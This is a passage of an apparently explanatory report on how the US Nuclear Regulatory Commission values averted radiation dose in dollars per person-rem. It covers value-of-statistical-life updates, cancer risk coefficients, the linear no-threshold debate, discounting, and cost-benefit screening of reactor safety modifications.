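On its regulatory analysis web page, last updated in March 2026, the NRC gives the conversion factor as $7,300 in 2025 dollars, with a VSL of $12.6 million. The sensitivity values are now $4,300 and $10,700. They are no longer set 50 percent below and above the main value, because the NRC started from the $5.3 million and $13.2 million VSLs it derived from the Transportation Department's guidance. Under the method in its 2022 report, the low value would have been about $3,600. The change makes it somewhat easier for a safety measure to pass the low-value test.

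The rules for updating a VSL can matter more than its starting value. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Inflation alone brings that to $11.8 million in 2025, or about $6,900 per person-rem. Projecting the Transportation Department's 2014 formula to 2025 and adding inflation gives about $14.6 million, or $8,500 per person-rem, though this is not the department's own current figure. The two agencies' values were 7 percent apart in 2014 and on this calculation are now 24 percent apart. Most of the difference comes from how they treat income growth. The Transportation Department's formula raises the VSL in full proportion to expected growth in real wages, while the EPA figure here includes no income growth. The NRC raises its VSL about half as much as the Transportation Department does for the same wage growth.

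The NRC has not used its updated value everywhere. According to the American Institute of Physics, the July 2026 proposal to replace ALARA still gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a threshold for reasonable cost. A licensee who compared that figure with costs at today's prices would undervalue averted dose by almost 30 percent. The factor has also risen by $2,100 since 2014, which exceeds the NRC's $1,000 threshold for re-evaluating the VSL and the risk coefficient, so a re-evaluation is already due.

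### Income, age and consent

How much people will pay for safety depends on how much money they have. With the NRC's elasticity of 0.5, someone with four times the income would have twice the VSL, so an agency that used individual values would protect rich neighborhoods more than poor ones. Agencies avoid this by using one national value. The EPA recommends its default VSL regardless of the age or income of the people affected.

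This addresses unequal protection but not who pays. The costs of regulation often reach people as higher prices, and a poor household might rather keep the money than buy safety at a price that reflects average incomes. As the EPA explains, passing a cost-benefit test means only that those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, so officials usually need separate information about who gains and who loses. The NRC also treats income inconsistently. It ignores income differences between people alive today, but its formula values the same risk about 6 percent more in 2025 than in 2014, after inflation, because people earn more.

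Age raises a similar problem. A child has far more years to lose than an 80-year-old, but a single VSL counts their deaths equally. The Food and Drug Administration often values years of life instead, using between $100,000 and $532,000 per year in the analyses that the NRC reviewed. At $300,000 a year and without discounting, the loss of 40 years of life would count as $12 million and the loss of five years as $1.5 million. There is little evidence for such values. Analysts can spread a VSL over a person's remaining years, but the White House budget office pointed out that this doesn't provide an independent estimate of what a year is worth. Assigning lower values to older people has also been unpopular. The EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, and agencies stopped the practice after the outcry.

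The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, tried using a higher VSL for children. Its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) recommended $26 million, twice the adult value. The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026 and went back to a single value for all ages.

In its withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2026), the CPSC said that the higher value for children depended on only four surveys, two of them from outside the United States. The surveys covered deaths from illness, not from unsafe products, and some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant. The commission also objected that the value assigned to a person would halve on their 18th birthday. These are good arguments against doubling the VSL for children, but weaker ones for treating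 all ages the same, because uncertainty about the size of a difference does not show that there is none.

The CPSC also had legal and political reasons. It worried that courts would strike down rules based on the higher value and that it would appear to exaggerate benefits. It also now considers itself subject to the budget office's guidance under Executive Order 14215. In its press release, the CPSC (2026) presented the withdrawal as part of its efforts to reduce regulatory burdens.

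The same order covers the NRC, which would probably find it difficult to adopt an age-specific VSL. But its 2022 report lets analysts account for age by using a different risk coefficient when an exposed population is unusually young or old. This changes the estimated number of cancers but leaves the value of preventing a death the same for everyone.

The objection from consent is about the use of wage data. A worker who takes a dangerous job for extra pay has chosen the risk and gets the money. People who live near a reactor may have had no say in the dose they receive, and nobody pays them for it, so wages may not be a good guide to what would be fair to them. People also tend to demand more to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one, but in its 1995 report the NRC treated the two amounts as interchangeable. If neighbors have a right not to be exposed, the larger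 amount is the relevant one, and the NRC's VSL is too low.

The NRC can reply that it must secure adequate protection regardless of cost, and that it uses the VSL only to decide how much further to go. Refusing to use a number at that point would not obtain anyone's consent either, because officials would still have to decide which improvements to require, and each decision would imply an unstated value. But this reply is weaker the more risk the adequate-protection standard leaves in place, because the neighbors bear that risk without having agreed to it.

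## From radiation dose to expected cancers

The other input to the conversion factor is the risk coefficient. Its current value is 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem, or about one expected fatal cancer for every 1,700 person-rem.

### Why the coefficient fell from 7.3 to 5.8

The 1995 coefficient of 7.3 in 10,000 came from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists whose recommendations many national regulators follow. Fatal cancers made up 5.0 of the 7.3, nonfatal cancers 1.0 and severe hereditary effects 1.3. The ICRP weighted the nonfatal harms by its own judgment of how severe they are compared with death.

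In 2007 the ICRP lowered its total to 5.7, mainly because better methods had reduced its estimate of hereditary harm. The EPA published a coefficient of 5.8 in 2011, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 10. The EPA used American cancer rates, whereas the ICRP averages rates from around the world.

The EPA coefficient of 5.8 includes only deaths, so it measures something different from the 5.7, although the numbers are almost the same. Counting deaths alone, the coefficient rose from 5.0 to 5.8, so the fall from 7.3 to 5.8 doesn't mean that scientists had come to think radiation safer.

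The NRC wanted a coefficient that counted only deaths because the VSL applies only to deaths. Multiplying the VSL by the ICRP's total coefficient would have priced nonfatal cancers and hereditary disease as fractions of a death. Those fractions came from the ICRP's experts rather than from evidence about what people would pay to avoid these illnesses.

The choice of coefficient affects the dollar value of a person-rem less than the uncertainty in the coefficient does. With the VSL held at $9.0 million, the EPA's interval gives values from $2,500 to $9,000 per person-rem.

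### Adding up very small doses

Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the two populations below count the same, because their collective doses are equal. (The 10 rem is assumed to arrive slowly, and the last row uses 2014 dollars.)

| | 1 million people at 0.001 rem | 100 people at 10 rem |
|---|---|---|
| Collective dose | 1,000 person-rem | 1,000 person-rem |
| Added risk of fatal cancer per person | 5.8 in 10 million | 5.8 in 1,000 |
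| Expected fatal cancers from the dose | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Expected deaths from other solid cancers | About 200,000 | About 20 |
| Value of preventing the dose | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |

A dose of 0.001 rem is less than a third of what a passenger gets flying across the United States. Nobody could observe the 0.58 deaths among the 200,000 others, so the $5.2 million in that column depends entirely on the model.

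In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP endorses collective dose for comparing ways to protect people, but advises against using it to calculate cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. The NRC uses collective dose to compare safety measures, as the ICRP intended, but it gets the dollar value by calculating deaths, and its conversion factor doesn't distinguish trivial doses from larger ones.

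### The case for a threshold, and the case for linearity

Much of the evidence that radiation causes cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses almost instantly. Among them, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, the effect is too small to separate from ordinary variation in cancer rates.

The cancer risk from small doses is hard to measure, mostly for statistical reasons. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers such as leukemia) regardless of NRC decisions. Even if researchers knew that baseline exactly and everyone in a study received the same dose, the study would need about 19,000 people at 10 rem, 1.9 million at 1 rem or 190 million at 0.1 rem for the extra deaths to be twice the typical random variation. Real studies also have to account for differences in smoking, diet and general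 health, which can easily affect cancer deaths more than a small dose does.

People who believe in a threshold note that cells detect and repair damaged DNA, and that some of the cells' defenses become more active after a small dose. If these defenses can keep up with the damage at low doses, extrapolating from the bomb survivors exaggerates the risk. Some also argue that low doses are beneficial, an idea known as hormesis.

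The reply is that cells already suffer DNA damage from other causes, and their defenses sometimes fail, which is one reason people get cancer without any unusual exposure. A little more radiation adds to the damage those defenses must handle. NRC staff made a version of this argument in 2012, reasoning that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single track of radiation through a cell could do no harm. They saw no reason to think the body's defenses work differently against tumors caused by radiation than against other tumors.

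This reply seems stronger than the argument for a threshold, because a threshold would require perfect repair, and showing that repair exists doesn't show that it is perfect. But the reply doesn't establish that risk is exactly proportional to dose, since a small dose could carry some risk and still be much less harmful per rem than a large one.

### What the studies of nuclear workers found

Nuclear workers are a better guide than bomb survivors to the effects of the doses the NRC regulates, because they receive small doses over many years and wear devices that record them. The largest study of them is the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS). In *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers in France, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (2023), David Richardson and colleagues followed 309,932 workers for 10.7 million person-years, during which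 103,553 died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

Richardson and colleagues compared death rates among workers with different cumulative doses, ignoring each worker's most recent ten years of exposure because solid cancers take time to develop. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 27 to 77 percent. A gray is a unit of absorbed energy. For the gamma rays and X-rays that account for most of these workers' exposure, it equals about 100 rem. A worker who had accumulated 10 rem would therefore have a solid cancer death rate about 5 percent higher.

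Restricting the analysis to cumulative doses below 10 rem roughly doubled the estimated risk per rem, but made the estimate less precise. If there were a threshold below which radiation caused no cancer, the estimate would be expected to fall instead. Smoking and asbestos are the obvious alternative explanations, but excluding lung cancer and cancer of the lining of the lungs changed the main result only modestly.

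A second INWORKS analysis, published in 2024, found that deaths from leukemia (excluding chronic lymphocytic leukemia) also rose with dose. The relative increase was larger, at 268 percent per gray, but there were only 771 such deaths, and the confidence interval ran from 113 to 455 percent.

The solid-cancer result is a 52 percent increase in risk per gray. For a 20 percent lifetime risk, that adds about 10 percentage points per 100 rem, or 10 in 10,000 per rem. This rough estimate is at the top of the EPA's interval and would put the NRC's conversion factor at about $9,400 in 2014 dollars. It ignores differences in age at exposure and assumes that the increase lasts for life, so it is no substitute for the EPA's model. But it suggests that LNT does not obviously exaggerate the risk at the doses these workers received.

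Those doses were still far above a thousandth of a rem. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) described recent worker studies as evidence of risk below 100 millirem. This looks like a confusion of units, since the low-dose range in INWORKS went up to 100 milligray, about 10,000 millirem. The conversion factor has reasonable support when most of the person-rem come from people who each receive several rem, but much less when they come from millions of people who each receive a thousandth of a rem. An analyst could show how well supported an estimate is by reporting how much of the total comes from each range of doses.

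### The NRC's decisions in 2021 and 2026

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop basing its radiation standards on LNT. The petitioners relied heavily on hormesis. Among other changes, they wanted to double the yearly dose limit for workers to 10 rem, raise the public limit to match, and end the lower limits for pregnant women and children.

The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found "no compelling evidence" on whether hormesis was valid for setting radiation protection requirements, and noted that no authoritative national or international scientific advisory body supported using it that way. The burden of proof was on the petitioners because the NRC had adopted LNT in 1991 as a policy for use while the science was unsettled. The NRC had to show only that nobody had established a better model, not that LNT was correct at very low doses.

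In May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC by executive order to reconsider LNT. The order described the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis," according to Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. The NRC still kept a linear model in its July 2026 proposal, finding that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" exists. It also rejected the order's suggestion of determinate limits, which are fixed doses below which the NRC would treat the cancer risk as zero.

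A threshold would in any case have made the NRC's present dose limits, which it wants to keep, harder to defend. The agency cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. Workers may receive up to 5 rem a year, so a limit meant to rule out any risk of cancer would have to be much stricter than the current one.

The proposal is less firm about very low doses. The NRC wrote that the margins of error at these doses include the possibility of no health effects, and it called treating every tiny dose as harmful "overly simplistic." It therefore wants to keep the linear model but give less weight to the assumption that no dose is too small to cause harm, mainly by removing the ALARA requirement.

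The NRC is right that the risk might be zero, but its discussion concentrates on the possibility that LNT overstates the risk, and the worker data also leave room for a higher risk per rem. The conversion factor does not reflect the NRC's doubts either. Its low value for sensitivity tests is $2,600, but if there were a threshold, the value of preventing a sufficiently small dose would be zero.

The added risk to an individual is small under either risk factor. Pappas reports the NRC's estimate that receiving 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. That increase matches 70 years of exposure at a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem. At the 5.8 in 10,000 used in the conversion factor, the lifetime risk would be about 20.4 percent.

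### The correction for high doses

The 5.8 in 10,000 already includes a reduction for small or slow doses. Radiation generally does less damage per rem when the body receives it gradually, partly because cells have time to repair themselves. To estimate risks at low doses, scientists divide the risks observed at high doses by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor," for which the EPA uses 1.5. Without that divisor, the coefficient would be 5.8 × 1.5 = 8.7 in 10,000.

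The NRC tells analysts to remove the divisor when a person receives more than 20 rem in total or more than 10 rem an hour. The calculation then becomes:

$9,000,000 × 0.00087 = $7,830

The NRC rounds this to $7,800 per person-rem. Its example is a reactor accident that instantly gives part of the population 30 rem each. If 1,000 people received that dose, the collective dose would be 30,000 person-rem, and preventing it would be worth $234 million instead of $156 million. (The $7,800 also happens to be the NRC's high value for sensitivity tests, but that is a separate adjustment.)

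With this correction, two accidents with the same total person-rem have different values if more people exceed 20 rem in one of them, so an analyst can't always rely on collective dose alone. The correction also makes the value jump at the cutoff. At low dose rates, preventing a 19-rem dose to one person is worth about $99,000, while preventing a 21-rem dose is worth about $164,000. The body's response presumably doesn't change so abruptly at 20 rem, so the cutoff is best understood as a convenience.

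The size of the divisor is also a matter of judgment. The ICRP uses 2, which would reduce the EPA coefficient to about 4.4 in 10,000 and the conversion factor to $3,900. The worker studies suggest a smaller divisor. INWORKS measured slow exposures, and the rough figure of 10 in 10,000 is higher than the EPA's coefficient would be even with no divisor. If further studies confirm that slow doses are as harmful per rem as fast ones, $7,800 would be a better value than $5,200 for ordinary exposures too.

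### Injuries and early deaths

Besides early deaths, the NRC excludes tissue effects, such as radiation burns, from the conversion factor. Neither input is valid in those cases.

The coefficient predicts cancers, which usually appear years later, and does not cover acute injury. Without treatment, a dose of around 400 rem within a few hours kills about half the people who receive it. At the high-dose rate of 8.7 in 10,000 per rem, the calculation would give each person exposed a 35 percent chance of fatal cancer but would omit the roughly 50 percent chance of dying much sooner from acute injury. Above about 1,150 rem, it would give a probability of fatal cancer greater than 100 percent.

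The VSL fails too, since it applies only to small changes in risk and not to the life of an identifiable person.

The boundary between tissue effects and random effects is not fully settled. Regulators have traditionally treated cataracts as a tissue effect with a threshold, which the ICRP puts at about 50 rem. But the NRC acknowledges growing evidence that cataracts may occur at lower doses, or may be random effects like cancer. If so, some cataracts would occur at doses where the NRC uses the conversion factor, but the factor would not include them.

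### Valuing cancers that people survive

The EPA estimates that radiation causes about one nonfatal cancer for every fatal one. After removing nonfatal cancers from the conversion factor, NRC staff drafted a separate method for valuing them in *Monetary Valuation of Nonfatal Cancer Risk for Use in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, Appendix K to the agency's regulatory analysis guidelines (NUREG/BR-0058). The NRC asked for comments on the draft in a July 2022 Federal Register notice.

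The staff would have preferred to use evidence of what people will pay to avoid nonfatal cancer, but they found little of good quality, so they used quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year of illness counts as a fraction of a QALY. Two years with a quality of life of 0.7 equal 1.4 QALYs, 0.6 fewer than two years in full health.

To estimate the loss from cancer, the staff modeled people who fall ill at about 50. They started from the median age of Americans, 38.5, and added 13.6 years for the cancer to develop. They chose breast cancer and the most common type of lung cancer because the EPA projects that radiation causes more cases of breast and lung cancer than of other solid tumors.

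For each disease, the model moves a group of patients from year to year between states such as being disease-free, having a recurrence and dying. Each state has a quality-of-life score. The staff averaged the scores across the group and compared them with those of healthy people of the same age, whose quality of life also declines with age. The average loss was 0.89 QALYs for breast cancer and 1.62 for lung cancer, not counting years lost to early death. The staff used the midpoint, 1.26.

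They then needed a price for a QALY. They divided the VSL by the 33.2 QALYs that an average 40-year-old has left:

- $9,000,000 / 33.2 ≈ $270,000 per QALY
- $270,000 × 1.26 ≈ $340,000 per nonfatal cancer
- $340,000 × 0.00058 ≈ $200 per person-rem

The last line uses the EPA's estimate for nonfatal cancers, which is also 5.8 in 10,000. Adding the $200 to the $5,200 for deaths gives $5,400 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. The staff's range for the nonfatal part was $75 to $370.

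The calculation values a nonfatal cancer at a surprisingly low figure, less than 4 percent of a death, so including as many nonfatal cancers as fatal ones raises the total by only about 4 percent. The Institute for Policy Integrity had proposed adding 20 percent. The calculation leaves out medical bills and lost earnings, which an analyst would have to add separately. It also prices a QALY by spreading the VSL over a person's remaining years, an approach that the White House budget office had said does not provide independent evidence.

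Lung cancer makes up half of the average, which is odd because most people who get it die of it. Using breast cancer alone would give a lower value. The draft is more useful for showing that a plausible method produces a small number than for setting that number.

Harms other than cancer could matter as much. At an NRC public meeting on the QALY approach, the Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether the agency would include heart disease caused by radiation. The draft excludes it, citing a 2011 EPA finding of no evidence that low-level exposure raises the risk. It also excludes hereditary disease, which researchers have not observed in the children of atomic bomb survivors. However, the staff cited a United Nations estimate that the hereditary risk is about a tenth of the risk of fatal cancer. If hereditary effects were valued like deaths, they would add about $520 per person-rem, more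 than twice the amount for nonfatal cancers. That is probably too high, because many hereditary conditions are not fatal.

Appendix K never became final. The staff sent a revised version to the Commission in *SECY-23-0016* in February 2023. On May 3, 2024, the Commission's secretary, Carrie Safford, announced that the commissioners had approved the staff's request to withdraw the appendix and the rest of the revised guidelines. The staff were to revise the guidelines to follow the budget office's November 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis, combine them in one document and ask for public comment again.

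The NRC does not appear to have issued a new version. Its web page for Noto (2017), *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, still lists the revision as a draft for comment. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke its 2023 guidance and reinstate the 2003 version, so the staff's 2024 instructions are out of date.

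## Calculating the dollar benefit of a safety improvement

The conversion factor is the dollar value of averting one person-rem. To value a safety improvement, an analyst also has to estimate how many person-rem it would avert, and when. This estimate is fairly simple for routine releases, because a plant emits small amounts every year. For accidents, the analyst multiplies a very large dose by a very small change in probability.

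The method comes from the NRC's regulatory analysis guidelines, NUREG/BR-0058, and a 1997 handbook, NUREG/BR-0184, which Noto's draft revision of the guidelines combines into one document. For a plant that is already running, the benefit to public health is:

benefit = ΔF × D × R × (1 − e^(−rt)) / r

- ΔF is the reduction in accident frequency per year.
- D is the dose to the population from one accident, in person-rem.
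- R is the conversion factor, in dollars per person-rem.
- r is the yearly discount rate above inflation.
- t is the number of years the plant has left to run.

### A worked example

Suppose a modification would reduce the frequency of a severe accident by 2 in 100,000 a year. An accident would give the surrounding population 500,000 person-rem, and the plant has 20 years left. At a 7 percent discount rate:

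- 0.00002 × 500,000 = 10 person-rem a year
- 10 × $5,200 = $52,000 a year
- (1 − e^(−0.07 × 20)) / 0.07 ≈ 10.76
- $52,000 × 10.76 ≈ $560,000

The third line applies discounting, which makes 20 years of benefit count as 10.76 years. The formula uses an exponential because an accident could happen at any moment, whereas ordinary yearly discounting assumes every loss occurs at the end of a year.

| Dollars per person-rem | Benefit at 7 percent | Benefit at 3 percent |
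|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (1995 value) | $215,000 | $301,000 |
| $5,200 (2014 dollars) | $560,000 | $782,000 |
| $7,300 (2025 dollars) | $786,000 | $1,098,000 |

On public health alone, a modification costing $400,000 fails at the 1995 value and passes at $5,200, whichever discount rate the analyst uses.

The $560,000 is the loss from an accident multiplied by the reduction in its probability, then discounted. One accident would cause about 290 expected cancer deaths, which the conversion factor values at $2.6 billion. The modification lowers the chance of that accident over 20 years by about 1 in 2,500, and $2.6 billion divided by 2,500 is $1.04 million before discounting. Spending the $400,000 would almost certainly prevent nothing, and the case for it depends on how reliable the 1 in 2,500 estimate is.

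### Where the accident numbers come from

The frequency and the dose come from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which has three stages. In the first, modelers list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each happens and how likely the plant's safety systems are to fail in response. From these estimates they calculate the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel badly enough to threaten a harmful release. In the second stage, they estimate how often radioactive material would escape the containment, the heavy structure around the reactor. In the third, they estimate the consequences outside the plant, including the population's dose and the economic losses.

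The 500,000 person-rem in the example would be an average over accidents of very different sizes. Suppose the containment fails early in a fifth of the averted accidents, exposing the population to 2.1 million person-rem each time, and mostly holds in the rest, which cause 100,000 each. The early failures then account for 8.4 of the 10 person-rem a year. A modification that prevented only the milder accidents would achieve 80 percent of the reduction in frequency but only 16 percent of the health benefit. The NRC therefore has analysts multiply frequency by dose for each category of release and add the results. If a modification makes accidents less harmful without making them rarer, analysts calculate this total for the plant with and without the modification and take the difference.

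Many frequency estimates cover only accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant and leave out external events such as earthquakes. Noto's draft compares estimates with and without external events, using license renewal reviews for 82 reactors. Including external events raised the estimated core damage frequency by a factor of 1.2 to 12, with an average of 3.2. If the $560,000 covered internal events only, and the modification reduced both kinds of risk in the same proportion, the full benefit would be $1.8 million at the average multiplier and $6.7 million at the highest. Using $5,200 per person-rem instead of $2,000 would raise the benefit by a factor of at most 2.6, which is less than either of those multipliers.

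Estimates for a single plant also change when analysts revise its model. Pacific Gas and Electric's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant License Renewal Application* describes a long series of revisions to the model of its California plant. One raised the contribution of medium-sized coolant leaks to large early releases because the leaks now seemed more frequent. Another upgraded the earthquake model to meet a 2009 industry standard. The plant's earthquake risk is also in dispute. NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2025) answered a petition from three groups that wanted the plant closed immediately over "the unacceptable risk of a seismically induced severe accident." The dollar benefit of any earthquake protection there is proportional to the disputed accident frequency.

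Operating experience is too short to settle such arguments. For one common type of pressurized-water reactor, the average core damage frequency from internal events is 3.9 in 100,000 a year. Applying the average multiplier for external events raises it to about 1 in 8,000. At that rate, a fleet of 100 such reactors would have a core damage accident about once in 80 years. One accident in half a century would be unsurprising at that rate or at three times that rate. The higher rate would raise the $560,000 to $1.7 million.

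### Discounting deaths

The NRC uses a discount rate of 7 percent for its main result and repeats the calculation at 3 percent, following the White House budget office's guidance. It gives two financial reasons for discounting. Money available today can earn interest, and people prefer certain consumption now to uncertain consumption later. A death in 20 years is as serious as a death today, but at 7 percent, dose averted 20 years from now counts for only about a quarter as much as dose averted today.

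The best argument for discounting health benefits is that agencies discount costs. Suppose $1 million would avert 200 person-rem this year. The same money invested at 7 percent would grow to nearly $2 million in ten years and could then avert almost 400 person-rem. An agency that valued every person-rem equally, whenever it occurred, would do better to wait. It would face the same choice ten years later, so it would never spend the money.

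This is a good reason to discount at whatever return the money could earn, but it doesn't show that 7 percent is the right rate. In the worked example, using 3 percent instead raises the benefit by 40 percent. The choice of rate matters much more over long periods. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $1,150 today at 7 percent and $52,000 at 3 percent. The NRC therefore tells analysts not to use 7 percent when a requirement's effects last more than 100 years, and to show the undiscounted figures as well.

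The formula also holds the conversion factor constant for the rest of the plant's life, although the NRC's update method would raise it as people earn more. If real earnings grew 1 percent a year, the benefit in the example would be only about 4 percent higher.

A larger omission is the delay between exposure and cancer. The NRC has analysts convert dose into dollars in the year of the exposure and discount from that year. If an accident happens in year 15 and someone dies of the resulting cancer in year 35, the calculation discounts the death by 15 years, not 35. When NRC staff drafted their method for nonfatal cancers, they assumed that a cancer takes 13.6 years to develop. Discounting the worked example by a further 13.6 years reduces the benefit to about $216,000 at 7 percent and $520,000 at 3 percent, so the $400,000 modification would cost more than its benefit at 7 percent.

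It isn't obvious that the NRC should correct for the delay alone, because its VSL also leaves out any cancer premium, which understates the benefit. The two omissions would cancel out if people valued avoiding a cancer death 2.6 times as much as avoiding a fatal accident at a 7 percent discount rate, or 1.5 times as much at 3 percent. A premium of 50 percent seems plausible, but 160 percent would need strong evidence. Ignoring the delay therefore probably overstates the benefit at 7 percent and may not matter much at 3 percent.

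### The other losses an accident would cause

Public health is one of four benefits that analysts add together before subtracting the cost of the improvement:

net value = public dose + worker dose + offsite property + onsite costs − cost of the improvement

Worker dose includes the dose to emergency crews during the accident and to cleanup workers over the following years. Offsite property covers land, food and water, and indirect losses such as reduced tourism. Onsite costs are mainly cleanup and replacement power, which is the extra cost of getting electricity elsewhere for as long as the reactor would have run. If the reactor could be repaired, the analyst would also include repair costs.

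Cleanup alone can be very expensive. At Three Mile Island it officially lasted from 1979 to 1993 and cost about $975 million, not counting the reactor's final dismantling or the disposal of its melted core. An accident can also close undamaged reactors nearby. The other reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until October 1985, and the two undamaged units at Fukushima Daiichi never restarted.

Noto's draft estimates costs for a hypothetical 910-megawatt reactor with 24 years left to run. At a 7 percent discount rate, reducing its accident frequency by 2 in 100,000 per year would save $260,000 in cleanup and $200,000 in replacement power, in 1993 dollars. The total is about $750,000 in 2014 dollars. The table adds this total to the worked example, along with invented values for worker dose and offsite property.

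| Loss avoided | Assumed size per accident | Benefit at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Public dose | 500,000 person-rem | $560,000 |
| Worker dose | 20,000 person-rem | $22,000 |
| Offsite property | $1.5 billion | $323,000 |
| Cleanup and replacement power | As for the hypothetical reactor | $750,000 |
| Total | | $1,655,000 |

Public dose is only about a third of the total benefit. With all four parts included, the benefit would have been about $1.3 million even at $2,000 per person-rem, well above the modification's $400,000 cost. The conversion factor is most likely to decide the outcome when a measure reduces dose without protecting a reactor or other property, as with routine exposure.

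The largest item in the table is money that the plant's owner would lose. If the owner believed these estimates, it would have good reason to make the modification without an order from the NRC. For backfits, the NRC subtracts the owner's savings from the cost of the measure instead of counting them as a safety benefit. This doesn't change the net value, but it means the savings can't help show that a measure brings a substantial increase in protection.

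Installing the modification can also expose workers to radiation. If they received 20 person-rem, the analyst would subtract $104,000. The calculation gives every person-rem the same value, even though the workers' dose is certain and the averted public dose is an expected value.

Mental distress is another harm that the NRC recognizes but doesn't price. It appears to have been the main health effect of the Three Mile Island accident, and parents who had lived nearby still worried more about their children's health ten years later. Studies after Chernobyl and Fukushima also found lasting anxiety. The draft guidelines call for analysts to consider such effects but say they will rarely influence the result, because most requirements change a plant's risk only slightly. This is a weak reason for leaving them out, because a slight reduction in accident frequency lowers expected distress by the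 same proportion as expected cancers, which the NRC does count.

### The screen before the dollar comparison

Many proposals never reach this calculation. If the NRC wants to impose a new requirement that goes beyond adequate protection on a whole class of reactors, the staff first check it against the safety goals that the Commission adopted in 1986. Under one of those goals, the average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby reactor should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. This screen is meant to keep the agency from working on risks that are already acceptably low, even where reducing them further would be worth the cost.

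The staff use core damage frequency as a practical substitute for the goal on cancer deaths, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The Commission has not adopted that number as a safety goal. How a proposal is handled depends on how much it would reduce this frequency and on the chance that, if the core were damaged, the containment would fail early or the release would bypass it.

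| Reduction in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Chance of early containment failure below 10 percent | Chance of 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Compare costs and benefits, as a priority | Compare costs and benefits, as a priority |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Managers decide whether to continue | Compare costs and benefits |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Normally no action | Managers decide whether to continue |

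For proposals in the top row, the staff must also consider whether the problem concerns adequate protection or compliance. If it does, they cannot use cost as a reason not to act. The modification in the worked example would reduce the frequency by 2 in 100,000, with early containment failure in a fifth of the accidents, so it would go on to the cost comparison.

The screen can stop a measure that is clearly worth its cost. Suppose a $10,000 change would reduce core damage frequency by 5 in a million per year at a plant with a reliable containment, where an accident would cause a dose of 100,000 person-rem. The health benefit over 20 years would be about $28,000, nearly three times the cost, but the screen would normally rule the change out. Screening out small improvements saves NRC staff time and spares plants many minor requirements. But many such changes could together make a substantial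 difference, so under the guidelines staff should evaluate related issues together.

The screen also does not apply when the NRC relaxes a requirement. The staff must then show that protection would still be adequate and that the savings justify the change. If the savings were large enough, the agency could therefore remove a cost-effective measure that the screen would have prevented it from adding.

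The screen also doesn't work for measures that only limit the release after the core is damaged. These measures don't change core damage frequency, so they would always score zero. The NRC judges them case by case.

### Severe-accident reviews at license renewal

The NRC uses the dollar calculation for license renewals as well as for new requirements. An applicant for renewal must consider ways to reduce the risk of severe accidents, unless the NRC has already considered them for that plant. The applicant uses the plant's PRA to find the main sources of risk, lists possible changes to equipment, procedures or training, and estimates the benefit and cost of each.

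The improvements that pass are often modest. The *Diablo Canyon Power Plant License Renewal Application* lists four that an earlier review had found cost-beneficial at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota:

- another route for water from the refueling storage tank to the pumps that inject it into the reactor's cooling system
- a study of how quickly a pump building would heat up without its normal ventilation
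- a reliable backup source for refilling the storage tank
- a backup supply of compressed air for instruments and controls inside the containment

Pacific Gas and Electric checked whether Diablo Canyon had the weaknesses on the list. For the first, it noted that the plant already had a pair of redundant valves in the water line. An improvement that is worth its cost at one reactor may add very little at another, even when the dollar value of dose is the same.

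A plant doesn't have to adopt an improvement just because the improvement passes the cost-benefit test. License renewal is about managing the aging of long-lived parts that work without moving, such as pipes and structures, so a plant can renew its license without adopting an improvement unrelated to aging. The NRC could still try to require the improvement as a backfit, but it would then have to show a substantial increase in protection.

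For new reactor designs, applicants first calculate the benefit of eliminating all severe-accident risk and compare it with the cost of each possible improvement. An improvement that costs more than this maximum benefit can't pass the cost-benefit test. Suppose an average pressurized-water reactor of the type described above has 20 years of operation left and an accident would cause a dose of 500,000 person-rem. Eliminating its internal-event accidents would have a public health benefit of about $1.1 million. The AP1000, a newer design, has an estimated core damage frequency from internal events of 2.4 in 10 million a year. With the same dose per accident and 40 years of operation left, eliminating its internal-event accidents would be worth only about $8,400.

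Hardly any change to a nuclear plant costs less than $8,400. If the estimate is right, the designers have already removed nearly all the risk worth paying to remove. But that conclusion depends on a frequency of about one accident in 4 million years, which nobody can check against experience and which excludes earthquakes and accidents during shutdown.

The NRC is revising the regulations behind these reviews. In July 2025 Safford announced that the Commission had approved changes to Part 51, its environmental rules, to reflect Congress's 2023 amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed under President Trump's 2025 order on reforming the agency, would amend both Part 51 and the license renewal rules in Part 54.

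### Close results and missing data

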